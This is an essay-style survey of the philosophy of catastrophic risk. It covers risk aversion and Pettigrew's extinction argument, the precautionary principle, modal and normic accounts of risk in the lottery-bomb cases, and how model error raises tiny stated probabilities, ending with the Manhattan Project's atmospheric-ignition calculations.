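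Giving extra weight to worse outcomes makes an unlikely disaster somewhat more important, but a reasonable person would not multiply the risk by a thousand. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If $r$ is a power of $p$, that limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, and the one-in-a-million chance then has the weight of about 21,000 deaths.

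The main evidence that sensible people reason this way is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and you choose between gambles A and B, then between C and D:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
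| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to choose B over A and C over D. But A and B pay the same on tickets 1–89, as do C and D, and on the other eleven tickets the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. So nobody can make both choices by maximizing the expected utility of the money. With $r(p) = p^2$, both choices make sense for anyone who thinks that going from $1 million to $5 million is worth between about a fifth as much and twice as much as the first million.

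Defenders of expected utility reply that someone who gives up a sure million and then draws ticket 100 will regret it bitterly, and that if we count the regret as part of the outcome, choosing B and C no longer conflicts with the theory. But it isn't obvious that everyone who prefers B is thinking about regret. Some may simply want to be safe.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that risk aversion might be a reason against working to prevent human extinction, even though it seems to favour preventing the worst disasters. His reason is that extinction may not be the worst thing that could happen.

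His target is longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. He assumes that an outcome is as good as the total pleasure in it minus the total pain, and he imagines a donor choosing between a charity that prevents extinction and one that brings it about peacefully. His model has four futures. Utility is in years of extremely happy human life:

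| Future | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | $10^{19}$ |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | nearly 99% | $10^{11}$ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | $10^{4}$ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | $-10^{19}$ |

Either charity can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. Donating to the charity that prevents extinction has much higher expected utility, because the long happy future is a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one. The donation adds about a billion years of extremely happy life in expectation.

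Now suppose the donor is moderately risk-averse, with $r(p) = p^{1.5}$. The long happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is $r(10^{-5})$, or about 3 in 100 million. The long miserable future is the worst, so its weight is $1 - r(1 - 10^{-7})$, or about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one but has nearly five times the weight. By this measure, the donor does better to support the charity that brings about extinction.

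Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who aren't risk-averse. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would continue and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are risk-averse, a donor whose choice affects future generations should be cautious on their behalf, whatever his own attitude to risk.

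Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case more simply. The leader should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient is in general.

They add that the attitudes of future people can't guide choices that determine who those people will be. Suppose you could have a cautious child now, who would face a 50% chance of a very happy life and a 50% chance of a very unhappy one. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would love risk and have a merely satisfactory life for certain. If you went by the attitude of the child you had, either choice would turn out to be wrong, because the cautious child's attitude favors having waited and the bold child's favors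 not having waited.

Mogensen finds a related difficulty. He argues that to respect people's attitudes to risk, you should work out how good each person's prospects are by that person's own standard and then combine the results. But someone who will never exist if humanity dies out has no level of welfare in that outcome, so the calculation is missing a value.

These objections weaken the extension of the argument to everyone, but they don't affect the original donor, who is risk-averse himself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's best reply to him is that if he fears a long miserable future, he can work against the things that might produce one, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever his attitude to risk, it is better to turn a chance of misery into a chance of a decent future than into a chance of extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. People want children,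 so the realistic means would be violent, such as a great war, which could make a miserable future more likely.

That seems to defeat the recommendation, but it doesn't entirely resolve the puzzle, because a donor who could choose only between Pettigrew's two charities would still get the same answer, which most people would find absurd. Pettigrew also reports that, with an exponent of 1.5, the answer reverses if the long happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed. He doesn't claim to know what to conclude, and he hopes that readers won't redirect their donations. In an earlier exchange, continued in Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020), he argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. He could avoid his own conclusion by returning to that position.

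### The precautionary principle and maximin

Everything so far requires probabilities, or at least numbers that somebody is willing to treat as probabilities. The precautionary principle is supposed to help people who lack them. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and holds that a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

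This version of the precautionary principle directly rejects the argument from no guarantee, but it is very weak. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, calls it a truism, because no reasonable rule would make people wait for full certainty before taking a cost-effective precaution against serious damage. He contrasts it with a stronger version from the risk researcher Terje Aven, which doesn't limit precautions to cost-effective ones. It says that if an activity could have serious consequences and there is scientific uncertainty about them, people should either take precautions or not go ahead. For Aven, scientific uncertainty means that nobody has an accurate model for predicting the consequences, or that the model's inputs are too uncertain.

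Maximin is a more exact rule. A person following it compares the worst possible outcome of each option, however improbable, and chooses an option whose worst outcome is no worse than any other's. Somebody who always followed it would never cross a road for a dropped ten-dollar bill, because the worst result of crossing is death and the worst result of staying put is probably losing ten dollars.

Defenders of maximin therefore limit when it applies. John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable when the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the best guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner later proposed these conditions as the core of the precautionary principle, adding that the threats must be realistic and not merely imaginable. Crossing the road doesn't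 meet the conditions because people know roughly how dangerous it is. The one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people doesn't meet them either, because its probability is given.

Sometimes the evidence only narrows a probability to a range, such as a 10% to 20% chance of a climate catastrophe. A cautious person can then calculate each option's expected utility for every probability in the range and choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. People who find it too pessimistic can instead compare options by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utilities, giving the lowest more weight the more pessimistic they want to be.

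Rendall defends the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that when humanity's survival is at stake, well-grounded fears should take priority over equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall thinks that people who care about expected value have reason to adopt it as a rule of thumb, because otherwise they would take gambles with humanity's survival too lightly. But he would apply it only to a few apocalyptic threats, such as thermonuclear war. If people applied it to every disaster they could imagine, the rule would forbid both action and inaction, since either could conceivably end in catastrophe.

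### Trading catastrophic risk against ordinary goods

Few people think we should never accept a greater risk of catastrophe for some other benefit. Suppose a project would raise the world's income by 0.1% but also slightly increase the chance of human extinction. Anyone who maximizes expected utility must accept the project if the added risk is small enough. Many people dislike that conclusion, but they routinely accept small risks to their own lives for small benefits. Most defenders of the precautionary principle also allow some trades of this kind, to avoid the charge of absolutism, but Stefánsson objects that they can't do so consistently.

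He begins with a version of the principle that ignores small differences in risk. It implies that when two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, we should prefer the one with the lower risk, as long as neither risk is negligible and the difference is large enough. Suppose one percentage point is large enough, and a power station has some risk of catastrophe. A second design adds a tenth of a point of risk but supplies much cheaper electricity, so a defender who allows trades may judge it at least as good. The same goes for a third design, which adds another tenth of a point and another benefit, and so on. After ten steps the risk has risen by a full point, and the principle implies that the last design is worse than the original. But if each design is at least as good as the one before it, the last should be at least as good as the original.

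Another version sets a threshold and prefers an option whose risk of catastrophe is below it to one whose risk is above it. This avoids the problem with the power stations but creates another. Suppose a regulator is considering a hundred farm chemicals. Each one's benefits outweigh the small risk it adds, and each risk is below the threshold, so she approves them one by one. But together they take the risk of catastrophe over the threshold, and the principle implies that she should have rejected the whole set. This can happen even if the chemicals don't interact. To be sure of avoiding this, she would have to consider every chemical that anyone will ever submit, all at once.

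Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, objected to an earlier proof by Peterson because nobody with only rough information can say exactly how much benefit offsets a given increase in risk. Stefánsson's proofs avoid this objection because they require only that some benefit at least offsets some increase in risk. A defender could also refuse to accept any increase in risk for any benefit, but Stefánsson considers that too implausible to discuss seriously, which seems right.

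The best reply is probably to keep the threshold and accept what follows for the regulator, which Stefánsson himself allows a defender might be able to do. When risks add up, whether she should approve the hundredth chemical depends on the ninety-nine she has already approved, just as whether you can afford a coat depends on what else you have bought this month. She could set a limit on the total risk and keep a running account. She may still use up the limit on mediocre chemicals before a valuable one arrives, but people who manage money have the same problem and still budget. Stefánsson also limits his results to cases where people can at least say which outcomes are more likely, so they don't apply to complete ignorance. Nor do they apply to people who use the principle as advice about how to investigate a risk rather than as a rule for choosing.

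Nobody in these debates thinks that a disaster stops mattering as soon as it becomes unlikely. People who maximize expected utility reduce its weight in proportion to its probability, and risk-averse people in Buchak's sense reduce it somewhat less. Defenders of maximin don't reduce it at all, but they apply their rule only when they have no reliable probabilities. Defenders of the precautionary principle come closest to dismissing unlikely disasters, since most of them would ignore a negligible risk, but even they need a better reason to call a risk negligible than that the disaster probably won't happen.

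## Lottery cases: equal chances that seem unequally risky

Two disasters that are equally probable and equally bad have the same expected loss, and even Buchak's formula for cautious people gives them the same value. Some philosophers think one of them can still be riskier.

Duncan Pritchard published the best-known example in 2015. An evil scientist has hidden a large bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time. Pritchard describes two versions:

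- The lottery bomb will explode only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw.
- The freak-events bomb will explode only if three things all happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs (a mile and a quarter). Accrington Stanley, the worst football team left in the FA Cup, must beat Manchester United, the best, by at least ten goals. And the Queen of England must spontaneously speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech.

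The odds against the six numbers coming up are about fourteen million to one, and Pritchard stipulates the same odds against the three freak events. He still thinks the lottery bomb is clearly far riskier, because it could so easily explode. Some set of six numbers has to come up, and a few colored balls would only have to fall in the right way. The other bomb would explode only if a great deal went strangely.

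Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, gave 105 people in Britain almost the same descriptions. When asked which bomb they would rather live near, 55 chose the freak-events bomb, 17 chose the lottery bomb and 33 had no preference. But 61 judged the two bombs equally risky, and only about a third thought the lottery bomb riskier. So Pritchard's preference seems common, but most respondents didn't share his judgment about the risk. The survey was small, and both questions were on one page, so answers to one may have affected answers to the other.

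Someone might prefer the freak-events bomb even if the real risks are equal. Ebert and colleagues point out that people tend to think events more probable when they can easily imagine them. Anyone can picture six numbers coming up, but imagining the Queen saying a sentence in Polish takes a story to explain it. People may also disbelieve the stated odds. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 against a similar football result, in which Newport County would be drawn against Manchester City in the cup and win by at least ten goals. If each of the three freak events has a 1 in 5,000 chance, and they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 125 billion. A reader who substitutes these odds for the stated ones should think the freak-events bomb about 9,000 times less likely to explode than the lottery bomb.

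Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, doubt that a mental shortcut explains the difference. They argue that people usually give up a hasty judgment when they learn the relevant facts, but here everyone knows that the odds are equal and the lottery bomb still seems riskier. This reply isn't very strong, because the people in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment also knew the odds of an electric shock and largely ignored them.

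### Three accounts of risk

On the probabilistic account, the risk of an event depends on how probable it is, given the evidence, and how severe it would be. Philosophers usually set severity aside here because it is the same for both bombs. On this account, the two bombs are therefore equally risky.

Pritchard prefers a modal account. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and it is close if little about the actual world would have to change to produce it. On the modal account, the risk of an event depends on how close the nearest world is in which it happens. A world in which the six numbers come up is very close to ours, while a world with all three freak events is far away, so the lottery bomb is riskier.

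Ebert and colleagues developed the normic account, which replaces closeness with normality. When you say it's "not normal" that your car won't start, you mean that something must explain it, such as a dead battery, and not just that it rarely happens. To judge the risk of an event, the account considers the worlds that fit the evidence and picks out the most normal one in which the event happens. The more normal that world is, the riskier the event. Any six lottery numbers are as normal as any others, and nobody would need a special explanation if these six came up, but a ten-goal win for Accrington Stanley would need one. So the lottery bomb is riskier on the normic account too.

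The modal and normic accounts give different results in other cases, because closeness depends on the facts and normality depends on the evidence. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, imagine someone whose partner left the office on time to catch a reliable train. If she has in fact missed it, the risk that she missed it is high on the modal account. It is low on the normic account, because her missing the train would call for an explanation. In another of their examples, a lactose-intolerant person has eaten a cheese sandwich without knowing that the cheese was vegan. His risk of a stomach ache is high on the normic account and low on the modal one.

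An article in The Philosophers' Magazine defends the modal account with Alex Honnold's climb of El Capitan without ropes. Honnold was so skilled that he was unlikely to fall, but one misplaced foot would have killed him, so he could easily have died. The article concludes that he took a huge risk that we miss if we look only at probabilities. I don't think the example shows this. His chance of dying was surely far higher than that of someone walking up a path. Death is also about as severe as an outcome gets, so even a one in a hundred chance of it, which would count as "unlikely", would be an enormous risk to take.

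### What happens to be true

The actual world is closer to itself than any other world could be. So on the modal account, any bad event that actually happens had the greatest possible risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues think this makes the account useless for decisions. Suppose you want to drill into a wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and need to know the risk that the wall contains asbestos. If it contains asbestos, the modal risk is as high as it can be. If it doesn't, the risk is lower. So you can't establish that the risk is low until you have established that there is no asbestos, and by then you no longer need to know the risk.

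Pritchard replies that the actual risk is different from a reasonable assessment of it. A driller with good but misleading evidence could reasonably but wrongly judge the risk to be low, just as people can be reasonably wrong about anything else.

Martin Smith answers him in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023). Suppose a neighbor tells you to go ahead and drill as long as no wall in the neighborhood contains asbestos. The advice is safe but doesn't help, because you can't reasonably judge that all the walls are free of asbestos unless you can judge that yours is, and then you don't need to think about the others. "Drill as long as the modal risk is low" fails in the same way, with close worlds in place of the neighbors' walls. People need to be able to say "the risk is low, but it might still happen", and on the modal account that amounts to saying "it won't happen, but it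 might".

Smith himself thinks risk is relative to evidence. Suppose two people have bet on heads, and only one has seen the coin land heads. The one who hasn't seen it can truthfully say there is a high risk of tails, while the other can truthfully say there is none. Kaplan and Garrick made much the same point with the example of a man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox.

Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts the consequence that Smith finds absurd. If somebody shoots you, you weren't safe from being shot, whatever your evidence was. Similarly, if a man has spent over a month in a house with enough nuclear waste under the garden to kill him, he is at high risk of dying from radiation. Grossi thinks it would be odd to add that the risk of the waste being there was low, since the waste is the only source of the danger.

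His treatment of lotteries is less convincing. Yen mortgages her house to buy all but one of a million lottery tickets, and Triss buys the last one and wins. Since Yen has lost, Grossi says, there is an extremely high risk that the bank will take her house, so there must also have been a high risk that she would lose. But the bank's estimate of both risks rises only when it learns the result. Before the draw, it could have put each at about one in a million. Grossi has identified a sense in which people weren't safe from what happened to them, but people can't use it to decide what to do beforehand.

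### Longer odds and accumulating risks

The normic account avoids the problem with the asbestos, because abnormal things do happen. However, Ebert and colleagues raise a difficulty for both it and the modal account. Suppose the scientist's lottery draws six numbers between 1 and 99 instead of between 1 and 49, which makes the odds against an explosion more than a billion to one. The balls could still easily fall that way, and nobody would need a special explanation if they did. So the accounts rank the three bombs as follows, assuming that none of them actually explodes:

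| Account | Greater risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Lottery bomb and freak-events bomb, equally | 99-number bomb |
| Modal | Lottery bomb and 99-number bomb, equally | Freak-events bomb |
| Normic | Lottery bomb and 99-number bomb, equally | Freak-events bomb |

The modal and normic rankings look wrong. If each bomb could kill all eight billion people on Earth, the expected loss would be about 570 lives for the lottery bomb and about 7 for the 99-number bomb. It would be well worth paying the scientist to switch to the longer odds, but on the modal and normic accounts the switch wouldn't reduce the risk.

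Risks also don't add together on these accounts. The closest world in which you roll a five or a six on a die is either one in which you roll a five or one in which you roll a six, so the risk of "five or six" can't be greater than both individual risks. The same is true if we rank worlds by how normal they are. Ebert and colleagues count this in the accounts' favor because people do reason this way. Someone worried about being late for work may tell himself that he is unlikely to be late because his car is unlikely to break down and the roads are unlikely to be jammed. Courts do something similar when they convict a thief after the prosecution has proved each element of the crime separately beyond reasonable doubt.

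Hirvelä and Paterson think this counts against the accounts instead. If one man owes you a hamburger when you roll a six, and another owes you one when you roll a five or a six, the second clearly has the greater risk of losing a hamburger. I agree. The directors of the firm with six separate threats of bankruptcy would make a serious mistake by looking only at the worst one.

Hirvelä and Paterson also object to the normic account with a spaghetti example. A dry noodle bent from both ends breaks into three or more pieces, which reportedly puzzled the physicist Richard Feynman. After breaking enough noodles, you know that the next one will break this way too, but Hirvelä and Paterson think the result still calls for an explanation. The normic account would then make it low-risk, although you know it will happen. A defender could reply that, after a hundred noodles, a clean break in two would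 need explaining instead. The example at least suggests that normality needs a more careful definition than "needs no explanation".

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* concludes that neither the modal nor the normic account of risk is acceptable in a theory of how people should decide. If two dangers are equally probable and equally severe, it is hard to see why the modally closer one would give us more reason to remove it. Pritchard notes that people near the lottery bomb would await the draw tensely, and sparing them that would be a benefit. But their anxiety doesn't make the bomb any more likely to kill them.

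### Combining the accounts or keeping several

Hirvelä and Paterson try to combine probability and closeness in a single measure. They give each possible world $w$ a similarity $s(w)$ to the actual world, above 0 and up to 1. The risk of an event $p$ is then the share of the total similarity that belongs to worlds in which $p$ happens:

$$R(p) = \frac{\sum_{w\,:\,p \text{ happens}} s(w)}{\sum_{w} s(w)}$$

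Suppose there are only five worlds, with similarities of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. An event that happens only in the two worlds with similarity 0.7 has a risk of $1.4/3$, or about 0.47. One that happens only in the worlds with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 has a risk of $0.6/3$, or 0.2. Each event happens in two of the five worlds, but the one in the closer worlds is more than twice as risky.

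On this theory, the lottery bomb is riskier than the freak-events bomb because it explodes in closer worlds, and riskier than the 99-number bomb because it explodes in a larger share of worlds. Risks add up as they should, and nothing becomes maximally risky just because it happens. But the actual world is still the most similar, and Grossi objects that this makes the face a fair die will land on slightly riskier than the other five. The theory therefore reduces the problem with the asbestos but doesn't remove it.

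Hirvelä and Paterson propose using their measure in place of probability in decision theory, which I think is a mistake. Suppose a government can disarm either 1,000 lottery bombs or 1,001 freak-events bombs. Each bomb has a one-in-fourteen-million chance of exploding and would kill the same number of people. Disarming the 1,001 bombs saves more lives on average, but an official who gave extra weight to closeness would disarm the 1,000.

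Other philosophers think there is more than one kind of risk. Ebert and colleagues suggest that "risk" is ambiguous between a probabilistic and a normic notion, so the one-third of their respondents who thought the lottery bomb riskier may have been applying the normic notion correctly. They cite Adam Bricker, who argued in 2018 that ordinary judgments about risk can track different measures in different conditions, apparently including modal closeness. Grossi also wants to keep modal risk alongside probability.

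Hirvelä and Paterson object that someone who recognizes several kinds of risk has to say which to use in a given case, and how to calculate with a mixture of them. O'Sullivan and Mace begin to answer this by asking what people need the concept of risk for. They suggest that people need it to make decisions that reduce bad outcomes under uncertainty. The form that risk takes in typical cases should then explain the forms it takes in less typical ones. When people are deciding whether to pay for a precaution, the form they need seems to be probability, because it determines how many lives the precaution can be expected to save.

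### The doomsday lottery

Yudkowsky noticed a similar pair of attitudes in himself in 2008, when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the world. Physicists had published arguments that it couldn't. He wrote that he would be much more alarmed by a lottery device with a well-defined one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider, which suggests he thought the collider's chance was lower. But he also asked himself whether he could make a million statements as authoritative as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He had to say no, which suggests he thought the chance was higher than one in a million.

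Yudkowsky admitted that these attitudes conflict and said he wasn't sure what to do about it. He wrote that if two maps disagree, you don't fix them by quickly scribbling on one until it matches the other, because both might then be wrong.

A commenter replied that somebody could exploit the conflict. Imagine a list of a million statements that Yudkowsky is equally sure of, one of which is the statement about the collider, and a villain who is willing to make exchanges:

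1. The villain plans to pick a statement from the list at random and destroy the Earth if it is false. Yudkowsky expects more than one of them to be false, so he would rather the villain ran a one-in-a-million lottery.
2. The villain agrees, then offers a change. He will first pick a number from one to a million. If it is 500,000, he will skip the lottery and destroy the Earth only if the collider would have done so. Yudkowsky accepts, because the collider alarms him less than the lottery.
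3. The villain makes the same offer for the number 499,999, using another statement from the list, and continues until every number has its own statement.

The villain will now pick a statement at random and destroy the Earth if it is false, which is the plan Yudkowsky wanted to get away from. If he had paid a cent for each exchange, he would be back where he started and about $10,000 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

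The argument shows that at least one of Yudkowsky's attitudes should change, but not which one. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's answer about the million statements was his honest estimate, and that overconfidence made him too relaxed about the collider. Yudkowsky replied that there are reasons both for and against giving an unlikely claim a chance above one in a million. It is extremely hard to be right a million times in a row. But people can also invent more than a million elaborate rival claims, and nobody can consistently give each a chance above one in a million, because the total would be more than 1.

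Another commenter suggested that a doomsday lottery is alarming partly because somebody must have built a machine that can destroy the world. Machines fairly often turn on by accident, so the real risk would be higher than the stated one in a million. If this was the source of Yudkowsky's alarm, it could be consistent with his answer about the million statements, although he did specify a well-defined chance. The suggestion doesn't explain Pritchard's example, because the scientist has built a bomb in both versions. The modal account fits both cases better, since the device could easily draw the fatal number, while the collider could destroy the world only if physicists were badly wrong. But the modal account doesn't make Yudkowsky's fears consistent just by fitting them, and the villain could still take his money.

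### Believing that the disaster won't happen

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose should be 0.999999. If such a high credence entitles you to believe that the ticket will lose, and not just that it probably will, then you may believe the same of every other ticket. Together, these beliefs amount to believing that every ticket will lose, but you know that one will win. This is the lottery paradox. Requiring a higher credence doesn't solve it, because a large enough lottery can meet any threshold below 1.

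One solution is to deny that you may combine many reasonable beliefs into a single belief that they are all true. Suppose a country has a million dams, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of bursting this year. An inspector could reasonably expect any particular dam to hold, but she shouldn't expect them all to hold, because the chance that at least one bursts is about 63%.

Many philosophers deny that the odds alone entitle you to believe that your ticket will lose. Hirvelä and Paterson report the common view that you can't know this from the odds alone, however long they are. If you read in the newspaper that another ticket won, you do seem to know that yours lost, even though newspapers may misprint results more often than once in a million times. The normic account explains this neatly. If the newspaper is wrong, somebody must have made a mistake, which would need explaining,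 but your ticket winning rather than another would not.

Courts seem to make a similar distinction. In one of Hirvelä and Paterson's examples, a bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses on that street. In another, each company runs the same number of buses there, and a witness who is 75% reliable says that the bus was blue. The probability that the Blue Bus Company is responsible is the same in both cases, but most people think a court could hold the company liable only if there is a witness.

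The same distinction applies to disasters. An engineer who has inspected a bridge may be entitled to say that it won't fall this year, because something would have to go wrong with the bridge or her inspection for it to fall. Someone who knows only that one such bridge in a million falls each year should say that it almost certainly won't. Yet the engineer could be more likely to be wrong, just as the newspaper could be less reliable than the odds. Being entitled to believe outright that a disaster won't happen therefore doesn't guarantee that the risk is smaller.

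Outright beliefs are harder to rely on when the stakes are high. Suppose you remember that a cake has no nuts in it, and you are 99.9% sure. You can tell a curious guest so, but if she has a deadly allergy, you should check the packet first. Some philosophers think that because more depends on your being right in the allergy case, you no longer know that the cake is free of nuts, or may no longer believe it outright. This view, called pragmatic encroachment, explains why "I know there are no nuts, but I'd better check" sounds odd. Critics find it strange that a guest's allergy could affect what you know about a cake. They can say instead that your belief is as reasonable as before, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone justifies taking a minute to check.

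I find the critics' explanation simpler, and both sides agree that you should check. When the stakes are high, believing that something won't happen doesn't justify ignoring the chance that it will. Someone who believes outright that a one-in-a-million disaster won't kill eight billion people, and plans as if that were certain, counts 8,000 expected deaths as zero. He can keep the belief if he still takes worthwhile precautions.

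## When the stated probability may be wrong

In most of the examples so far, the chance of disaster was given. In real decisions, someone has to estimate it and may get it wrong. Suppose a safety report puts the chance that an experiment will kill everyone at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that this figure is the chance of disaster assuming the report's argument is sound.

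Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

Here $P(X \mid A)$ is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is its probability if the argument is flawed. The report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks solid, so you put the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. Suppose you also think that disaster would be very unlikely even then, and put its chance at one in a thousand too. The probability of disaster is

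$$(0.999 \times 10^{-9}) + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-3}) \approx 10^{-6},$$

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the stated figure, and with eight billion people at risk it raises the expected loss from 8 lives to about 8,000. Almost all of it comes from model error, the possibility that the argument is mistaken. If the report's authors redid their sums and got one in a trillion, you would have hardly any more reason to relax.

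The same doubts would barely change a stated risk of 10%, but they do affect a claim that the disaster is impossible, because even if $P(X \mid A)$ is set to zero, the risk is still one in a million.

The report put the risk at one in a billion, so doubt about its argument will nearly always push the figure up. The true risk can be only very slightly lower than that, but it could be much higher. If the report had put the risk at 50%, a mistake could just as easily have made the figure too high as too low.

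### How often careful people get it wrong

Ord and colleagues defend the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw with figures from other fields. One study estimated that biomedical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if readers checked every journal as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although they know that lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. None of these figures comes from safety reviews, which may get much closer scrutiny. The figures make one in a thousand a plausible guess for a careful argument, but it is still a guess.

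An argument can fail in its theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its calculations. If $T$, $M$ and $C$ stand for each of these being good enough, and errors in calculation are independent of the rest, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Los Alamos designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modeling error. They left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Lord Kelvin's error was in his theory. He calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he couldn't allow for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.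 Checking the arithmetic would have saved the spacecraft, but it wouldn't have corrected Kelvin's estimate.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

In 2010, the blogger Scott Alexander described the same problem as a difference between confidence inside an argument and confidence outside it. Inside an election model, the incumbent's chance of losing might be less than one in a billion. But forecasters sometimes misread polls or make coding mistakes, so someone who knows only the model's result should be a good deal less confident that the incumbent will win.

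It's tempting to conclude that nobody should ever accept odds of a billion to one. Lottery tickets show why this is wrong. Suppose you hold one of a hundred million tickets, exactly one of which will win, and you think there is a 1% chance that somebody has rigged the draw. If you have no idea whom the cheat favors, your ticket is just as likely to win a rigged draw as a fair one, so its chance is

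$$(0.99 \times 10^{-8}) + (0.01 \times 10^{-8}) = 10^{-8}.$$

Doubting that a lottery draw is fair doesn't by itself raise your ticket's chance of winning. The doubt can't raise every ticket's chance, since the chances have to add up to 1. It raises yours only if you have some reason to think a cheat would favor your ticket, for example because your brother-in-law runs the lottery.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay on forecasts of catastrophe, criticizes people who, because their reasoning might be wrong, never put the chance of an unprecedented disaster below about 1%. It gives the example of 40 coins, which have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of all landing heads if they are fair. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that a prankster has swapped them for two-headed coins, the chance of 40 heads is about one in a million. The possibility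 of a prankster doesn't raise the chance of a particular mixed sequence of heads and tails, though with fair coins that sequence is just as improbable as 40 heads. The essay is right that doubt doesn't impose a fixed minimum. How much doubt should change your estimate depends on what would probably happen if the argument behind it were wrong.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, according to *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). If that energy heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would later direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. According to Nautilus,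 Compton drove him to a lake so that they could talk in secret.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked through the physics, and their report dates from 1946, the year after the first test. The reaction could spread only if each new region of air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. The main loss was radiation from fast-moving electrons, and air is transparent enough for that radiation to escape. The physicists compared the two rates across a range of temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei reacted whenever they collided with enough energy.

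Even on these assumptions, the losses always exceeded the gains, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but only bombs much bigger than any then planned could have produced such temperatures. With bombs that big, electrons would also lose energy in collisions with light, which would widen the margin again.

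The three physicists gave no probability of disaster. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" of the air burning in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They also recommended more work, because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. In the formula's terms, they thought $P(X \mid A)$ was about zero but admitted that $P(\neg A)$ was non-negligible.

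In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. (Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the chance as one in three million.) Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist at Los Alamos, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had also said in the 1970s that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he apparently never corrected her, but the figure is no evidence of the actual risk either way.

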